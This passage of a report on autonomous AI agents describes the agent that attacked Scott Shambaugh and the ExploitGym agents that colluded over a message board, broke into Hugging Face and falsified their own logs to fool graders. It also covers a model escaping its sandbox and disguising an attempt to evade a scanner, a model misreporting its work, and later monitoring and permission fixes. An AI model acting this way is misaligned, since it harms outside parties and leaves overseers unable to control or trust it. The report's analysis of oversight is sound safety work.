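| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and could have messaged the agent at any time; nobody else has the full records |
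| A person wrote it and pretended to be an AI agent | 5% | No such attack by an agent was known before; people have often posed as agents on Moltbook |

The agent's public record on GitHub shows activity at regular intervals for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. Shambaugh regards this record as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The regular activity makes the third explanation very unlikely, since no person works that way for 59 hours. It is weaker evidence for choosing between the first two, because the operator would have needed only a moment to send an instruction.

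On any of these explanations, a person contributed to the harm. Even if the operator never asked for the post, they gave a combative agent a blog, told it to respond without checking first and left it running for six days after the attack. Requiring approval for anything published under the agent's name would have kept the post as a draft, but that would have helped only if the operator had read it before approving it.

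### What better software can fix

Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that ordinary engineering can remove from those that come from the way language models work. Ash's missing delete function and the unreliable timers are of the first kind, and the February update partly repaired the timers. OpenClaw's heartbeat settings also make waste less likely, and the standard prompt now includes an instruction not to repeat tasks from earlier conversations. But these settings apply only to heartbeats and do not stop a background program that the agent has already started. To control such programs, the harness would need to list every program and timer an agent creates, give each an expiry date, and show the list to the owner.

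The harness can also check who is asking. If only the owner's verified account could request emails, Ash could not have given them to another researcher, however persuasive he was. Prompt injection is harder to prevent because the model receives the owner's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of text. Shapira and colleagues doubt that the model can ever reliably tell them apart.

Better models might make fewer false reports or notice that a task has no end. The experiment cannot show whether they do, because both of its models date from early 2026 and Anthropic has since released several newer ones. A useful retest would give new models the same tools and requests and count how often each failure occurs.

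### Who answers for the agent

If Muse or a Dot publicly attacked someone, the victim could complain to Meta or OpenAI, and the company could switch the agent off. No such company ran MJ Rathbun. GitHub could have blocked its account, and a model provider could have cut off its access, but the operator could have opened another account or switched to another model. Someone who runs an open model at home does not depend on a model provider.

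Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when Ash reset its email. They list the person who asked for the reset, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who let the agent run any command, and the company that trained the model, without choosing among them. Whoever is legally liable, the owner is the obvious person to handle day-to-day control, because only the owner can set the permissions, read the logs and shut the agent down. But developers choose the default settings, and many owners will never change them. Shapira and colleagues ask both owners and developers to state at least what human oversight exists and which failures it would miss.

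Holding the owner responsible also requires knowing who the owner is. Shambaugh wants rules that require agents to identify themselves and be traceable to their operators, and that oblige online platforms to enforce this. He did not know whose agent had attacked him, so he asked OpenClaw users on his blog to check what their agents had been doing. The operator, whose name he still does not know, later came forward. Shambaugh then asked for the agent to be shut down, and it stopped posting on GitHub.

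## The break-in at Hugging Face and what OpenAI changed

Like Shambaugh, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. The agents broke into its servers between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI had been running them in a test, but no one, including OpenAI, found out until 20 July that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the latter, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. The agreed scope of the investigation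 excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack, so nearly everything known about the delay comes from OpenAI.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use it to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

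The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these probably have no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to look for a way around the task.

On 8 July one agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that supplied software to all the sandboxes. Other agents found the request and replied, and agents began using the service as a message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others a research model that it never planned to release. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

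The agents divided up the work, and a coordinator agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments that might help the others.

### Why the agents attacked

Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive the scoring program, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

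METR concludes that this was also the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions to copy. METR's explanation fits better, because agents that already had the flag, and were often sure their task had no proper solution, had little use for solutions to copy. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly supports METR's explanation, since it describes agents that kept attacking days after they had found the right flag.

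Roughly 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent joined quickly. The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code collections and obtained passwords for other internal systems. Many noted in their written reasoning that this went beyond their task. One paused for that reason but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

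No person had authorized any of it. Grida's rule that an incoming event never adds to an agent's authority covers this mistake, but the harness has to enforce it, because an agent that has only read the rule can still be persuaded by another agent.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, again to mislead the scoring program. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false entries were in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Those transcripts still showed the agents' reasoning and preparations, so a careful reader could discover the deception, but someone who checked only the results of each action might miss it.

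### The warnings before the attack

Agents in training began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, before the July message board. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the notes and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

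A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service that held the notes. Staff who investigated on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not recognize the significance of the message board. Agents created the new board the next day.

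Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In most cases someone noticed something, but different people saw different signs. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needed clearer rules on when to report them and who may stop a run.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert came on 19 July, after the agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords.

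OpenAI found the attack on Hugging Face because its monitoring had detected an attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face might also have connected the attack to OpenAI first, because its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

Even after the alert, staff acted slowly compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began to stop the runs at 17:37. Between those times, the agents took control of more machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

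### The Medicare portal and the 84-day delay

OpenAI took much longer to discover an earlier incident. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its agents' past activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| Incident | Time until OpenAI noticed | Further time until it told those affected | Total |
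|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days | 1 day | 9 days |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | 84 days |

Better monitoring could have shortened the time until OpenAI noticed, but not the 10 to 40 days after that, which depended on how quickly people investigated and decided to inform the government.

A problem in a long run is likely to go unnoticed for some time. A chatbot's user sees each answer within seconds, but a test run may last for days and return only a score. If the score looks normal, staff have little reason to check how the agent got it. The agents also work at night and at weekends. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. The agents first extracted secrets from one of the company's servers, and less than 12 hours later they were running their own programs there.

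Running many agents in parallel also makes them harder to oversee because they produce so much text. The 70,000 messages amount to about 550 an hour. At ten seconds per message, one person would need nearly 200 hours to read them, and the transcripts are far longer. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and gave most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It estimates it used about $400,000 worth of model calls, more than twice the list-price cost of the whole Bun rewrite. OpenAI withheld figures on the length of the transcripts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much computation the attack itself took.

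Volume alone does not explain why OpenAI missed the message board, though. If a share s of all runs contains a problem, a random sample of n runs includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If OpenAI had launched 40,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have made up 3 percent. A sample of 100 runs would then have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The reader would still have had to find the relevant passage in a long transcript, but an AI system could have helped with that.

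The Medicare case is different because it involved one agent. If one run in a million opens files it should not, a sample of 100 runs has a one in 10,000 chance of including it. Reliably finding such a run requires a program that reads every run.

OpenAI already had programs of this kind, which read the reasoning that agents write down as they work. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's programming agents, but not on the ExploitGym tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI has since made the monitors better at recognizing the behaviour seen in the attack, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

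### From single actions to sequences

On 20 July, the day it traced the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about an earlier problem. The post describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some staff had been using internally. The model had already disproved a conjecture by Erdős.

In one test, the model looked for faster ways to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but it followed the benchmark's public rules, which call for submissions on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then posted the results.

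OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the next one to keep the scanner from recognizing it, and explained this in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was no longer enough, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve.

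For example, an agent might export a customer list, create a shared folder, move several files into it and make the folder public. Its user may have allowed each kind of action, so checking each action separately would let all four through. A monitor that reads the whole sequence can detect that the customer list is about to become public and pause the run so the user can decide.

Such a monitor also needs computation. In the earlier example of a 200-step run, a monitor that reread the whole record after every step would read about 42 million tokens, as many as the agent. If it checked only every 20 steps, it would read 2.3 million, but the agent could take up to 20 steps before the monitor caught a problem. Caching reduces the computation needed for frequent checks, which are important when a single step can delete or publish data.

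OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows the whole run, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. When it replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Staff then regained limited access, and OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the several weeks that followed.

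On the day OpenAI published that result, its security staff were removing 22 administrator accounts that agents in the ExploitGym tests had created. The result may still be accurate for the model it describes, but OpenAI had not monitored the tests in a comparable way.

Monitoring each agent's whole run separately may also be too narrow when hundreds work together, because each run may show only part of the plan. In July, one agent found the passwords and shared them, and others used them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI is therefore drawing up rules that make unauthorized coordination between agents a reason in itself to alert senior staff.

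### Pauses, restarts and a shelved model

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack on 25 July. On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold.

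By then OpenAI required monitors to read the reasoning of all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol in training and tests that involve tools. Staff now receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff had applied this rule to the alert on 19 July, they would have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule also means that staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

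On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October and counted the pause as 11 days, so it must have reacted on the day of the escape. That is much faster than in July, but we cannot tell from one case how many escapes still go unnoticed.

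OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the paused training, because of faults that matter most when the user is away. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

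OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to document safety before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument about a system's risks, supported by evidence, of the kind used in other industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities can bring behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubts that AI companies can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

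A safety case might not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and could have argued in good faith that it was secure. The case would have been more useful if OpenAI had also been required to explain how soon staff would notice an escape and who would stop the run. The earlier alerts would have shown that OpenAI had no good answer to these questions.

Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the internet and communicated across barriers, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. It published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that none of the ways out was both easy to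 use and hidden from its monitors. This leaves open whether agents could escape undetected with more effort.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

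By December, OpenAI was again training its frontier models and using them internally. Its most recent account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes training without live internet access, monitoring of all internal use that involves tools, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. OpenAI had released other models in the meantime but was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

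### How far the test setting explains the incidents

OpenAI stresses that the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in a test setting with reduced safeguards. The company had given them hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and removed the filters its customers' agents have. In later experiments, the normal ChatGPT harness and instructions reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often a Dot, for example, would do something similar.

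But a hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs a very large number of agents. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, 700 would become seven, and a single agent was enough to open the Medicare files. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, also took part in the July attack, although the research model did most of the damage.

The test setting also does little to explain the delay. OpenAI had to switch off filters that would have blocked the models in order to measure what they could do, but it could still have run monitors that alert staff, since an alert does not change the agent's score. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

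The reply is weakest in the Medicare case. Even if that agent also had reduced safeguards, the portal and its files were real, and the Australian government could not have known that the visitor was OpenAI's agent. A test setting also doesn't explain why OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the government after learning of the incident. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Affected organizations need to hear quickly, whatever setting the agent ran in, because until then they may not know they have a password to change or a leak to investigate.

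## Identity, permission and liability when an agent acts alone

When an agent sends a request to an online service, the service has to find out whose agent it is and what that person has allowed it to do. Most login systems rely on a person at a keyboard who proves her identity and then decides each step herself. A background agent works while she is away, so she has to give permission in advance.

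### Permission that outlasts its purpose

When someone connects her calendar to an app, a screen asks whether the app may only read her appointments or also change them. Once she gives permission, the app receives a credential, a string of characters that it presents with each later request. The standard behind these screens is OAuth. Many employers also use SAML, an older standard that lets staff log in once for all their programs and depends on an open session in a person's browser. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews about 80 standards, laws and papers, and judges SAML unworkable for agents and OAuth only partly suitable.

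OAuth can keep an app connected for months, which a background agent needs, but the permission stays the same while circumstances change. Suppose a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $100, then later freezes all refunds for a week while it checks its accounts. The agent's credential is still valid and the payment service has no record of the freeze, so an $80 refund goes through.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, define an attack that exploits this gap. If I is the set of actions the owner wants, the attack succeeds when the agent takes an action a such that

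a passes the site's access check, and a ∉ I

The attacker doesn't have to steal a password, only to influence an agent that already has access. Stronger passwords are no defence against this.

Many companies make the problem worse by giving several agents the same credential. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6 percent run them on shared keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials. If five agents share a key, the log of its use doesn't show which one acted, and cancelling the key stops all five.

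### A weekly order under a spending limit

AgentBound, a design that Kaul and colleagues published in June 2026, divides permission into two parts. The owner signs a long-lived grant, called a standing delegation, that names the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it may run and when the grant ends. The agent can't buy anything with this grant. A separate program, the AgentBound service, uses it to issue a new permission for each run, which covers only that run's task and soon expires.

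Suppose the owner of a café wants an agent to order supplies every Monday. She signs a grant allowing it to place one order a week with one wholesaler, at no more than $150 per order, for a year. She also writes rules, such as that the agent must consult her when any item's price has risen by more than 20 percent since the last order. The wholesaler publishes a description of what placing an order does, including that customers can cancel only within two hours.

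At six on Monday morning a timer starts a run. The service checks the owner's signature and confirms that the grant is still in force and that a week has passed since the last order. It then looks up the current version of her rules and issues a permission, valid for 15 minutes, for one order of up to $150.

The agent fills a basket. Before it can place the order, the service compares the basket with the grant, the owner's rules and the wholesaler's description. Each check results in "permit", "review" or "deny", and the strictest result applies:

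result = max(grant, rules, description), where permit < review < deny

| Monday's basket | Grant | Owner's rules | Wholesaler's description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $128, usual prices | Permit | Permit | Permit | The agent places the order |
| $128, coffee up 30 percent | Permit | Review | Permit | The order waits for the owner |
| $162, usual prices | Deny | Permit | Permit | The service refuses the order |

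If the owner approves the more expensive coffee at eight o'clock, the service would have to issue a new permission, because the 15-minute one will have expired. She can't approve the $162 order, because approval satisfies a rule that requires review but doesn't expand what the grant allows. She would have to sign a new grant with a higher limit.

These limits also cap the possible losses. Someone who stole the permission for one run could spend at most $150, at one wholesaler, within 15 minutes. Over the year the grant allows 52 × $150, or $7,800. The service must count the orders as well as check the amount of each, because an agent that loses its connection and can't tell whether the first order went through might place it again.

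The service records each decision in a receipt. For the basket with the more expensive coffee, the receipt would list the order, the grant, the versions of the owner's rules and the wholesaler's description, the result of each check, and the need for the owner's approval. The agent signs the receipt and the service then signs the whole, which makes later changes detectable. If the receipt also contains last week's coffee price, an auditor can repeat the checks and compare the results. This shows whether the order complied with the rules, but not whether the rules were sensible or the coffee arrived.

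To stop the agent, the owner revokes the grant, and the service issues no more permissions. The service also checks before each action that the agent's permission is still valid. To change a rule, she edits it, and the next run uses the new version without a new grant. Neither step cancels an order that the agent has already placed. Revocation also fails if the agent can still get in another way, such as by using the password to the café's account with the wholesaler, which bypasses the service.

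OAuth apps already use a lasting credential to obtain short-lived ones. AgentBound adds to this by giving each run the owner's current rules. In the refund example, the shop could add its freeze to the rules, and the next run would follow it.

Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported test results. They plan a benchmark of prepared cases with known correct decisions, which would measure how often the service decides correctly, how many forbidden actions it lets through and how much delay the checks add. They also plan to repeat the tests with some checks switched off, to see what each one contributes.

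The design does not try to detect prompt injection. If a stranger's email persuades the café's agent to order $140 worth of sugar, and no rule mentions quantities, the order passes every check. The design also gives online shops more influence, because a shop could describe every purchase by an agent as needing review. Kaul and Lan work for eBay, which runs one of the largest online marketplaces.

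### What an agent identifier would show

An agent identifier is information attached to an agent's requests that shows which agent sent them or who is responsible for it. The simplest could be a few words in the user-agent string, a line of text that browsers send to websites with their name and version. But whoever controls the browser can write anything there. A digital signature, which anyone can check, is much harder to fake because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

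A signature's usefulness depends on what it proves, and for the café's order the wholesaler mainly needs proof of the grant. The model's name would not help much, since thousands of agents with different owners may use the same model. A description of the agent's instructions and tools may soon be out of date, as OpenClaw agents can edit their own instructions. Otsuka and colleagues consider the standards for identifying a running copy of a program the most mature. These standards can prove that a request came from a known process on a known machine, but they don't limit what the agent does next.

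Proving a grant becomes harder when agents pass work to one another. If G₀ is what the owner allowed and G₁, G₂ and so on are what successive agents receive, then

G₀ ⊇ G₁ ⊇ G₂ ⊇ …

so that no agent ends up with more authority than the owner gave. A second agent that only compares prices should be able to read the wholesaler's website but not order from it. OAuth handles one such handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use that lets a website verify a whole chain. One proposal would send requests for approval to the owner's phone. They think this cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that many owners would approve without reading.

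With reliable identifiers, a website could limit how fast an agent loads pages, or block one badly behaved agent without blocking every customer of the same company. A bank that could see what the café owner had authorized could refuse a $900 payment. Scott Shambaugh could have reported the agent that attacked him to the issuer of its identifier.

Identifiers would be less useful against an agent that is trying to avoid detection, because it could leave the identifier out of its requests and look like an ordinary visitor. A company can prevent this for agents on its own machines by having its network sign all outgoing traffic. OpenAI could have done this for its test agents, and Hugging Face would then have known whom to contact. But agents that got around the network's controls would also have avoided the signature.

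The main objection to identifiers is privacy. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and reconstruct much of its owner's life. Browsing records can contain a lot of personal information. In November, two people sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent. They allege that Comet kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched this off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. One had used Comet for banking and medical questions, the other to research child custody proceedings. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

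Supporters of identifiers can reply that an agent could use a different one for each website. Only the issuer would know that these identifiers belong to the same person, and it would disclose this only under a court order. Number plates work similarly, since passers-by can note down a plate but only the registry knows who owns the car. The issuer's records would still be a tempting target for thieves and governments.

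This reply is stronger for purchases, where the shop usually learns the customer's name and address anyway, than for reading, which people can now do without identifying themselves. Requiring identifiers only when an agent buys or publishes something or logs in to an account would avoid much of the harm to privacy.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Identifiers also make agents easier to block, which is why Amazon wants Perplexity's agent to use one and Perplexity does not. Their dispute led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents may legally use a website on behalf of its customers, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

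In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, describes how the agent works. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks its agent, the Assistant, to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for the next step, and the Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

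Amazon first objected to a different Perplexity shopping feature in November 2024. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of breaking that agreement and disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Comet and Chrome are built on the same open-source software, so some resemblance is normal. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed Comet's user-agent string after Amazon blocked Comet.

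Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information by doing so and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. In March 2026 a district judge called the case close but concluded that Amazon would probably win, because Comet had the users' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon while the case continued,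 as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported. The appeals court put the order on hold about a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

Perplexity's defence was that the user's browser connects to Amazon's computers and Perplexity's own computers never do. It compared this to Apple's Safari filling in a user's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click. The Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so in Amazon's view its actions are Perplexity's.

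The appeals court agreed with Perplexity. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, which means a person or an organization. The court considered the Assistant a tool, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. Smith adds that the law is mainly criminal, so courts have to resolve any ambiguity against liability. If Perplexity's conduct counted as hacking, customers who used Comet might be accomplices to a crime.

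The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and could create security risks. Perplexity says Amazon's real objection is that agents don't look at advertisements.

The ruling concerns a temporary order and covers only access under the two hacking laws. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does, and whether the answer would change if Perplexity had more control over it. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

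Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon has since relied more on contract law. After Meta declined to remove Amazon from its Muse service, Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, citing conditions that its customers have agreed to. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

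On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had narrowed the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet reached a final decision.

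In the western states this appeals court covers, a company is for now unlikely to be liable for hacking if its agent works through a browser on the user's own computer, as Comet does. The website can still block the agent or enforce its terms against the user.

It is much less clear whether the ruling protects Muse or Dots. They browse from computers in data centres, so a machine controlled by Meta or OpenAI does connect to the shop. The user is also less directly involved. Someone who has just asked Comet to find a pair of shoes can fairly be described as visiting Amazon with a tool. That description fits less well if a timer starts the agent at six in the morning, months after the user gave permission.

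### Who pays for a mistake

The appeals court's view that the user is the one acting protects the developer, but it could leave the user responsible for an agent's mistakes, for example if the café's agent ordered $140 worth of decaffeinated coffee that nobody wants. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so older law applies. An agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe anyone money for the coffee.

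Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets two programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The wholesaler could therefore probably hold the owner to the order once the two-hour cancellation period had passed. Whether she could recover the money from the agent's developer would depend on their contract and on whether she could prove a fault.

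Records like AgentBound's receipts could help settle such disputes. If the order complied with the grant and her rules, she had allowed it, although she might still argue that the developer's model was defective. If the service let through an order for $162, its operator made the mistake. If the wholesaler had promised that she could cancel within two hours and then refused, she would have a claim against it. If she runs the agent herself, there may be no company to blame.

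People who never dealt with the agent's owner have no contract to rely on. Someone in Shambaugh's position would have to sue for a wrong such as defamation, and would first have to find out whom to sue.

### What the rules require of unattended agents

The rules written specifically for agents are voluntary, and the main binding law, the EU's AI Act, does not mention them by name.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which its media and technology regulator published in January 2026, comes closest to the café's situation. It advises organizations that deploy agents to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, and to decide when a person must approve an action. Singapore's cybersecurity agency published an addendum on securing agents in October 2025, which lists identity spoofing as a threat.

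In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre has also published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues judged that, by April, neither had produced instructions a developer could implement. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The AI Act binds companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. It covers agents because it defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the café's agent wrote to the wholesaler's sales staff, it would have to be clear that an AI system was writing. This duty applies to dealings with people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to a website's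 computers.

The AI Act has stricter requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. Suppliers must design these systems to keep automatic logs and to let people oversee and stop them. But an amendment in July postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. An agent that orders coffee would not normally count as high-risk. The law also doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what its owner allowed, as Otsuka and colleagues point out.

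The White House accord of 29 September applies to companies as a whole and is not legally enforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Rules | Binding? | Who they are for | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Organizations that deploy agents | Limits on access and set points for human approval |
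| NIST's work on agents | No | Developers and users of agents | No detailed requirements as of April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Disclosure to people now; oversight and logs for high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

Developers in the United States and Singapore therefore largely decide for themselves whether to check an agent's permission again at each run. The accord's external auditors could test whether such checks work at the companies that signed it, but they could not do so for OpenClaw's users.

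## What society is urged to prepare

With so few binding rules, most safeguards for unattended agents depend on the developer or the owner. Some researchers and company leaders propose shared systems for tracing agents and repairing the harm they do, while others propose stopping short of full autonomy. Still others want to slow the development of the most advanced models, or expect agents to spread slowly enough for ordinary regulation to keep up.

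### Shared systems for tracing and repairing harm

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that better-behaved models will not be enough, and that society also needs systems outside the agents that link them to people and let someone step in and undo damage. The paper compares this to road safety, where good training makes drivers safer but roads still need traffic lights and speed cameras.

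Suppose an agent pays a false invoice because of a fraudulent email. An identifier would let the bank trace the agent to its owner. An "oversight layer", which combines a monitor with a way for a person to intervene, could hold the payment. If the payment went through anyway, a "rollback" would reverse it, as banks already reverse fraudulent card payments. Online services could also give agents a separate channel, which they could close during an attack without shutting out human customers. For agents like OpenClaw, which no company monitors, Chan and colleagues would rely on reports from people and other agents that deal with these agents.

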